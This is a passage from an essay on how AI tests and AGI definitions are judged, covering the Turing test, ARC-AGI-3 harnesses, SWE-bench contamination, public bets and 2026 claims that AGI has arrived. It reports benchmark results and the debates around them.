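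The win gives her some reason to revise that estimate even before she learns how the machine works. Suppose she had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that search is enough and a 10 per cent chance that the machine has general intelligence. The win would raise the first probability to about 90 per cent and the second to only about 18 per cent. She thought general intelligence unlikely to begin with, so a weak test is the better explanation of the pass. But someone who is almost certain that no machine is intelligent could explain away every pass this way, so it is much better to check how the machine won.

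Ana was still wrong about chess. Her first set of numbers gave the machine only about a 10 per cent chance of winning. She should admit to other people that her prediction failed, as Hofstadter did in 1996. Otherwise, when she says that another task requires general intelligence, they won't know that her last judgement of this kind was wrong.

Under her second set of numbers, a general machine and a narrow one also have the same 0.1 chance of losing, so a loss gives her no evidence about which kind of machine played. A critic who dismisses machines' wins at a game therefore can't cite their losses at it as evidence that they lack intelligence.

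The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks people expected so much of chess because they assume that whatever is hard for them is hard in itself, and they find chess hard and common sense easy. In the same talk, summarised by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, she warned against assuming that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems and was at the same workshop, was readier than Mitchell to call a system intelligent when it is competent in one narrow domain. On his view, a chess program has some intelligence, and Ana's sums are only about general intelligence.

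### Four conditions for a fair change

The whole difference between 91 and 10 per cent came from changing 0.01 to 0.9. A critic who could choose that number freely could dismiss any result, so a fair change of test has to meet some conditions:

1. The critic shows what was wrong with the old test and doesn't merely assert it.
2. The critic names the new test before the results arrive.
3. The critic holds people to the new test too.
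4. A pass would count.

IBM's engineers explained Deep Blue's search, so anyone could check how it won. Calling a success "just pattern matching" doesn't show a flaw in the test in the same way, unless the critic explains how pattern matching could produce the result without the ability being tested.

Naming the test early matters because a critic who waits can always find something machines can't do yet and make that the test. Researchers who wait can likewise choose something machines already do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests an idea stated in advance. They complain that work on AI often blurs the two, and that a term as vague as AGI makes it harder to tell what an experiment was supposed to confirm.

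If most people would fail the new test, failing it can't show that a machine falls short of ordinary human intelligence. The test also serves no purpose if a pass wouldn't change the critic's mind. Searle avoided this second problem by never proposing a test.

gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, proposes a similar standard, which comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model of the planets to fit observations they already had. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only absorb bad news. By this standard, a critic may replace a test as long as the replacement predicts something.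 That covers the first two conditions well, but a critic could meet it by making a series of precise demands that no human being could satisfy.

### The Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's three-player game with LLMs. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Across 1,023 games, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers took turns as the interrogator and the human witness.

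Some of the LLMs got only simple instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some useful background such as recent news. Others were also told to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human:

| Program | With the persona | Without it |
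|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

An interrogator guessing at random would choose the program half the time. Turing forecast only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, and two of the models reached that figure even without the persona, about 25 years later than he predicted. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

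The results had been public since 2025 but caused little excitement. Scientific American remarked that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news, and took this as a sign of how far standards had moved. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Large language models pass the Turing test* thought it was too early to say that AI had passed. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result means we have to rethink what the test measures, and that it increasingly measures humanlikeness.

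The experiment shows a flaw in the test. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write software and ELIZA can do little more than rephrase a user's words. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without improving its reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. A witness's lack of knowledge was also one of the more reliable signs that it was human.

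The human witnesses' scores are another reason not to treat a pass as proof of general intelligence. They lost nearly three games in four to GPT-4.5, and nobody concludes that they lacked intelligence. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the witnesses would have done better if someone had told them to use slang too. A pass does show that these models are very good at imitating people in short conversations, and anyone who had said that no machine would manage this was wrong. As Jones and Bergen point out, a program can't win half its games just by being plausible, because it has to seem more human than an actual person does.

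Critics who say that five minutes is too short have a weaker case, because both LLMs still passed when the games lasted 15 minutes. Longer conversations or expert interrogators might identify them as machines, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying both. But a critic who now asks for an hour should also say what a pass at that length would show.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed his first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently someone learns a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People found most of the puzzles easy, while the best models of the time scored around 5 per cent, according to gus1365199. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 per cent. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025, and models took about a year to approach human level.

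ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In the spring the leading models scored less than 1 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

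Both scores are for the same model on the same unpublished games. The software around a model, called a harness, determines what the model sees and remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve their private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these features and 35.2 per cent in the standard harness.

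OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks before Astra's launch. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explained that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Bigio and Sanders estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 per cent.

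The complaint meets the conditions fairly well, although it looks like a company asking for an easier test. Bigio and Sanders identified the fault, showed its effect and published the alternative before anyone outside OpenAI had a score for Astra. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had pressed the last button. The 99.9 per cent therefore seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's models are treated alike, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

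It is unfair to compare scores from different harnesses. News reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's coverage did this too. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement.

ARC Prize also made the kind of admission that Ana owed, plainly reporting a result that refuted its own expectation. Its researchers had expected that even when an AI solved a game, it would need many more actions than a person. For the human baseline, they tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

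But ARC Prize doesn't accept the result as proof of AGI. It says it made this clear when it launched the test, so it isn't inventing an excuse. The games are also closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

When o3's results came out in December 2024, Chollet said we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If that is the test, he should replace each puzzle set once machines have solved it, because making a new set is a way to check whether such tasks still exist. gus1365199 defends the series on similar grounds, saying that each version specifies in advance which abilities machines still lack.

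A weakness of this condition is that nobody can tell when designers should give up, since they might find a suitable task next year even if they fail this year. Chollet would need to say how many people have to try, and for how long. Until then, how long each version lasts is useful evidence. The first lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months if one counts Astra's better score.

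ARC Prize's plans for the next version may also be hard to reconcile with Chollet's condition. It is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. These are worth measuring, but most people have never made a significant innovation, and none can redesign their own brain. A machine that failed such a test could still do everything that ordinary people find easy.

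Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a different doubt. They think ARC has become one more benchmark on which companies compete for the top score, and that publicity makes this worse. Their paper appeared before ARC-AGI-3, but the argument over Astra's two scores fits their criticism well.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. It has 2,294 problems, and a fix succeeds if the repaired program passes its developers' tests. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems that human reviewers checked. By early 2026 the top models were scoring near 80 per cent.

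In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* describes the audit behind this decision. OpenAI's evaluators reviewed 138 problems that a strong model could not reliably solve, and judged that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected correct fixes. The evaluators also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, a strong sign that the models had seen them in training.

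The 59.4 per cent is a share of only the problems that the evaluators had picked out as difficult for a model. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. If the tests for all 82 rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would have scored only about 84 per cent.

Bad tests make models look worse than they are, and contamination makes them look better. Sceptics who mention only contamination and enthusiasts who mention only bad tests are both being selective. The two faults can also combine. If a test requires a particular function name that the problem description never gives, a model that uses that name has probably seen the answer.

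Contamination makes a model without the ability more likely to pass, as search did for chess, so by Bayes's rule a pass is weaker evidence of the ability. OpenAI had therefore shown a flaw and not merely asserted one. The same standard applies to people, since a human programmer who hadn't seen the official fixes would also fail the bad tests. A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had come out before the audit, built partly from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent on it at its release, when comparable ones were scoring above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. But its problems are longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only some of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

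Contamination is hard to prove or rule out. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. But a review of 55 studies found no detection method that works reliably in every setting. Possible contamination is a reason to have less confidence in high scores on old public benchmarks, but it doesn't justify assuming that every high score is contaminated. The charge also makes little sense for a problem that nobody had solved before.

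A benchmark can also become unreliable without any leaked answers. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalized it to say that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. For example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

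OpenAI changed five of the figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it, TNW reports. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back again, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Commenting on OpenAI, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. One evaluator said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should say what they changed, which seems a reasonable minimum. An advocate of AI who picks the conditions after seeing the scores makes the same mistake as a critic who picks the test after seeing what machines can't do.

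### Bets on a test fixed in advance

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on their test long before any machine could pass it. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, published the rules. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to do two things to pass:

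1. It convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The rules also specify when the two men may change them, for example if the rules prove unfair or don't fit Turing's intention. This leaves some room for argument, but a critic who wanted a harder test after a machine passed would have to show that the agreed test was defective.

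Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't decide the bet, since their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes and the bet requires two-hour interviews. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent in response to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). If an AI does pass by then, Kapor will lose the bet, but he won't have to agree that the machine is intelligent. Fixing a test in advance prevents people from changing it later, but doesn't make it a good test. Jones and Bergen's findings about slang and small talk might also apply to the longer interviews.

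Gary Marcus has also tried to use bets to settle his disagreements. In 2022 he offered one to Elon Musk, with a list of tasks such as turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), other people's contributions raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's offer of a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent.

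The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Hardly anyone could do eight of them, so the list is a poor test of ordinary human intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage say the list is partly about matching leading humans, which makes the hard tasks reasonable. If AI systems manage only seven, Marcus will win the bet, but he couldn't fairly cite the result as evidence that AI falls short of most people.

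*2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus also predicted no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Models have changed so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to his chances now. Brundage has until the end of 2027, and Kurzweil has until the end of 2029.

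## Competing definitions of AGI and claims that it has arrived

Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks to settle their bet, but people haven't agreed on such a list for AGI. In 2026, well-informed people have claimed that AGI arrived years ago, that it arrived in September, and that AI still lacks something essential, though they were mostly talking about the same kind of machine. They disagree partly because some definitions of AGI have become easier to meet over the years and others have become harder.

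### Five definitions from 1997 to 2025

The earliest known definition of AGI comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human mind. The systems didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud measured their cognition by whether they could replace people at jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

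In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every computable environment μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, and agents that work this out sooner usually collect more reward, so the formula measures cognition and, indirectly, learning speed. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The formula also doesn't set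 a score that counts as AGI, so nobody can use it to show that AGI has arrived.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures economic output, and it comes close to building in the AI effect, because work that machines do cheaply stops being worth much. If software did nearly all translation for pennies, translation would make up a smaller share of valuable work, so work that machines still did badly would make up more of the total. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object instead that economic value is a contentious goal for research and that the charter treats it as the only one.

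In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a series of levels. A machine is "emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and "competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult. The next levels are "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). To count as general, a machine has to reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues deliberately based the levels on cognitive performance, regardless of how the machine works. They classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. But they didn't specify the tasks, or how many a machine must master to count as general, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

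In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors tried to define AGI more exactly, as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gave them equal weight in the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This definition also measures cognition but, like the others, doesn't directly measure how quickly a machine learns, which Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure.

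METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how easily the standard for AGI can rise. It begins with the common definition, a system that matches people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For the rest of the guide, METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. No person is an expert in most kinds of work, so a machine could match any individual person and still not meet METR's definition.

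### AGI in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. Their early agreements licensed OpenAI's technology to Microsoft but excluded AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved it. A later agreement, which leaked at the end of 2024, tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

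Hanna and Bender (2025) call the $100 billion profit measure much better defined than the charter's in *The Myth of AGI*. It is easier to check, but profit depends on the market as well as on what the machine can do. If only one company had a machine that could do any office job, that company might easily earn $100 billion. If five companies had machines just as capable, competition might push prices down until none of them earned that much.

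In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and expanded them to cover models built after AGI, so Microsoft would lose much less from a declaration than before. The companies didn't specify in the announcement which definition the panel would apply.

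### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies these definitions to GPT-6 Astra. The verdicts are rough because most of the definitions don't include a test that anyone could run.

| Definition | What it measures | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Cognition, by its usefulness at work | Probably not, since it can't replace people throughout a factory or an army |
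| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Cognition and, indirectly, learning speed | No verdict, because there is no pass mark |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Economic output | Probably not, since much valuable work is physical |
| DeepMind's levels (2023) | Cognition | Yes for "emerging", but "competent" depends on the choice of tasks |
| The leaked contract | Profit | Not so far |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Cognition, in ten parts | Probably not, because of its memory |

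The doubt about memory applies to all current models. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may therefore agree about everything it can do.

Others had clearly said years earlier that AGI had arrived. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the LLMs of the time were already general. They compared these models to ENIAC, which people recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's computers are far faster. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions.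 A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. This distinction is useful and would have improved Kelly's argument against superintelligence. But most people who hear that AGI has arrived will expect something at least as capable as they are.

### The exchange in *Nature*

The *Nature* commentary from early 2026 goes further and claims that LLMs have reached human level. Its authors are Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, who are philosophers, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary at length, and Erika Johnson summarised it for UC San Diego. The argument runs roughly like this:

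1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can, with breadth across many fields and real depth within them.
2. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or work like a brain, since we don't demand perfection or universal mastery of people either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, so we should judge machines in the same way.
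4. LLMs can hold a conversation, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of most people.
5. So LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and his colleagues also answer several objections, including that LLMs have no bodies. They reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio. They think demanding a body is an anthropocentric bias. But Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as DeepMind did.

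Another objection is that LLMs need vastly more data than a child does. Chen and his colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. This works for chess, because the slow learner has already finished learning, but it works less well for general intelligence, which is supposed to cover tasks that nobody has prepared for. Someone who needed ten years to learn each new game would play a newly invented one badly. The chess example doesn't show that LLMs can learn new tasks quickly, but they can pick up some from a few examples in a prompt, so the comparison with children may be less damaging than it looks.

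Chen and his colleagues answer the objection that LLMs don't set their own goals by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations, and complains that an example like this doesn't engage with that idea. The early definitions of AGI also differ on this point. Gubrud required only that people could use the machine, whereas OpenAI's charter requires it to be highly autonomous.

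The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He argued that a huge look-up table could, in principle, store a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this, and says that his point is conceptual. That is a fair objection to anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour. But Chen and his colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and it is good evidence if no unintelligent system small enough to fit in the universe could behave that way. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

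Maudlin argues more convincingly that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know, including how the thing came to behave that way. A student's perfect score means less if we know she had the answers in her pocket, and discounting it for that reason isn't bias. Chen and his colleagues can accept this and ask which fact about LLMs is comparable to having the answers. Training on human text clearly is for some exam questions, but it can't be for problems that nobody had solved.

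Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* that the commentary confuses benchmark scores with intelligence and weakens the original meaning of AGI. They compare LLMs to pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even ones they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. But an LLM that sorts photographs can usually also discuss them, so it has passed many more tests than the pigeons did.

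Their best evidence is a study in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the LLMs tended to stay confident. This is a weakness, and because it shows up in the models' answers, Chen and his colleagues would have to count it against the models by their own standard.

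Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about what the models can do, because even capable models can have little effect if companies are slow to use them. Some of their other economic evidence dates from 2023, when the models were much worse.

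Marcus, who wrote the reply with two co-authors, also helped write the 2025 definition with ten abilities. A machine could meet that definition by scoring highly enough on each ability, so he evidently accepts that the right tests could show general intelligence. He disagrees with Chen and colleagues partly about which tests could show it.

### Which side changed the definition

The early texts support part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint. Gubrud required machines that people could use in nearly any phase of industry or war, and Legg and Hutter added up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. Medals and exam results alone would not meet either definition. Chen and colleagues rely heavily on such results and explicitly reject economic usefulness as a requirement, so in this respect they have lowered the standard. The blog post *Turing cycles*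 (2026) points out that they make a related shift from "general intelligence" to the technical term AGI, as if the two were the same.

But Quattrociocchi and colleagues add their own conditions. They treat economic definitions as a recent departure, although the earliest known definition is about replacing people at work. They also object that LLMs may produce the right answers by the wrong process. Gubrud said the process didn't have to resemble a brain's, and Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent obtains. A requirement about process would therefore be new, though one can argue for it.

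The standard for AGI had already dropped in another way. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with them. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Anyone who accuses critics of moving the goalposts should also count this change, which made the standard easier to meet.

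Other people have set a higher standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI (in the loose sense) as one thing. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us and would learn and reason much better despite having read far less. No person meets that standard, so Bach can't use it to show that a machine falls short of human intelligence.

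Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and says that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd objection, because AGI is supposed to match human abilities. He also says that Astra lacks a creative spark. That criticism is more relevant, but nobody can check it until he specifies what would count as a spark.

### Declarations in 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice this year that AGI has been achieved, including in March when he spoke to the podcaster Lex Fridman. R&D World reports that in that interview Huang meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. A single lucky app would meet this definition, so his claim was much weaker than it sounded.

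On an earnings call in August, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Intelligence that is general only for certain tasks is hard to tell apart from narrow AI. Eleven days after the call, following the launch of Astra, he posted that "AGI has arrived". Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that he cited the pace of progress in OpenAI's models over four years, but that pace is not evidence that the models have reached any particular level. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

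OpenAI was vaguer. In the spring its president, Greg Brockman, had described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer, though its abilities would remain uneven. At Astra's launch in September he announced the start of the "AGI era" and suggested that people might one day see the model as a landmark. He could say this without claiming that any machine had met a definition of AGI. TechSpot's objection that Astra trails Claude in some areas has little bearing on whether Astra is AGI, because the best people also trail each other in some areas.

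ARC Prize, whose games gave Astra its most striking score, declined to call it AGI.

Claims about the "singularity" are a separate matter. Gubrud, who took the term from the writer Vernor Vinge, described it as technological progress accelerating to an essentially infinite pace. Machines could match people without ever improving that fast. In 2026 Elon Musk posted that the singularity had arrived, and a few weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. The Week explains Altman's singularity as the point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. Demis Hassabis had been more careful in May, when he placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills". Huang was willing to declare AGI but dismissed talk of a singularity as made up.

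Marcus complains that none of these executives has defined the term. If Musk and Altman meant that most people can't keep up with the news about AI, they are probably right, but that hardly needs a special word. If they meant that AI now speeds up its own development without more human help or more chips, the economists' estimates from September 2026 count against them, because they put the feedback below the level at which it would sustain itself.

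### Three explanations of the confusion

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the idea of AGI gets vaguer as machines get nearer to it. This makes sense, because a vague definition causes no trouble while every machine is far from meeting it. In 1997 no existing machine met any possible definition of AGI, and people could assume that a machine able to solve research problems in mathematics would also remember what happened yesterday. Some machines can now do the first but not the second, so whether they count as AGI depends on the definition, and people have to choose between conditions they had never needed to separate. Altman seems to have reached a similar view by 2024, when he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

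This explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but it doesn't explain why people choose the definitions they do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to treat AGI as a milestone at all. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which had immediate effects on the world. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They think companies will need decades to reorganise their work around even a very capable machine, as they did with electricity. AGI matters because of its supposed effects, but people have to define it by a machine's properties, which don't determine those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act.

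This argument is convincing for most of the economy but less so for AI research, where the companies that build the models can start using them the same day. If AI could improve itself in a self-sustaining way, progress could accelerate even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt it. That threshold would matter a great deal, though it might not match any definition of AGI. Declaring that AGI had arrived could also have had real consequences for Microsoft, but only because of the terms of a contract.

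The sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender, the linguist behind the octopus argument, say that the term AGI serves commercial ends. They call it a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that the promise of AGI helps executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They also say this promise helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in the United States, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They recommend asking anyone who promises or warns of AGI which social problems they want to cover up.

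This explanation fits Huang's declarations and the contract that measures intelligence in dollars well. It doesn't fit Gubrud, who introduced the term in a warning about war, or Chen and his colleagues, who criticise the industry for judging intelligence by profitability. Hanna and Bender also claim that AGI certainly doesn't refer to any imminent technology, but that doesn't follow from the vagueness of the term or the motives of the people who use it. "Rich" is also vague, and swindlers promise to make people rich, yet some people are about to become rich by any reasonable definition.

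## Effects on forecasts and on the argument about risk

A predicted date for AGI is meaningless without a definition of AGI. Surveys and forecasting websites have to choose a definition when they write their questions, and their wording can shift the predicted date by years or even decades.

### "Weakly general" and "general" AI on Metaculus

Metaculus, the website that collected forecasts on Kurzweil's and Marcus's bets, has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and another on when the first "general" one will. Nearly 2,000 people have answered each. The criteria for weakly general AI come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and those for general AI come from a summary on Longterm Wiki. The dates are from late October 2026.

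| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test | A much harder Turing test |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU |
| Technical skill | A score at the 75th percentile of students on the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90% on the APPS programming problems, with one attempt at each |
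| Other | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

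The model car requirement probably accounts for much of the three-year gap, since LLMs are already good at most of what the other requirements for general AI involve. Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can do office work has no reason to wait for an AI to meet that requirement.

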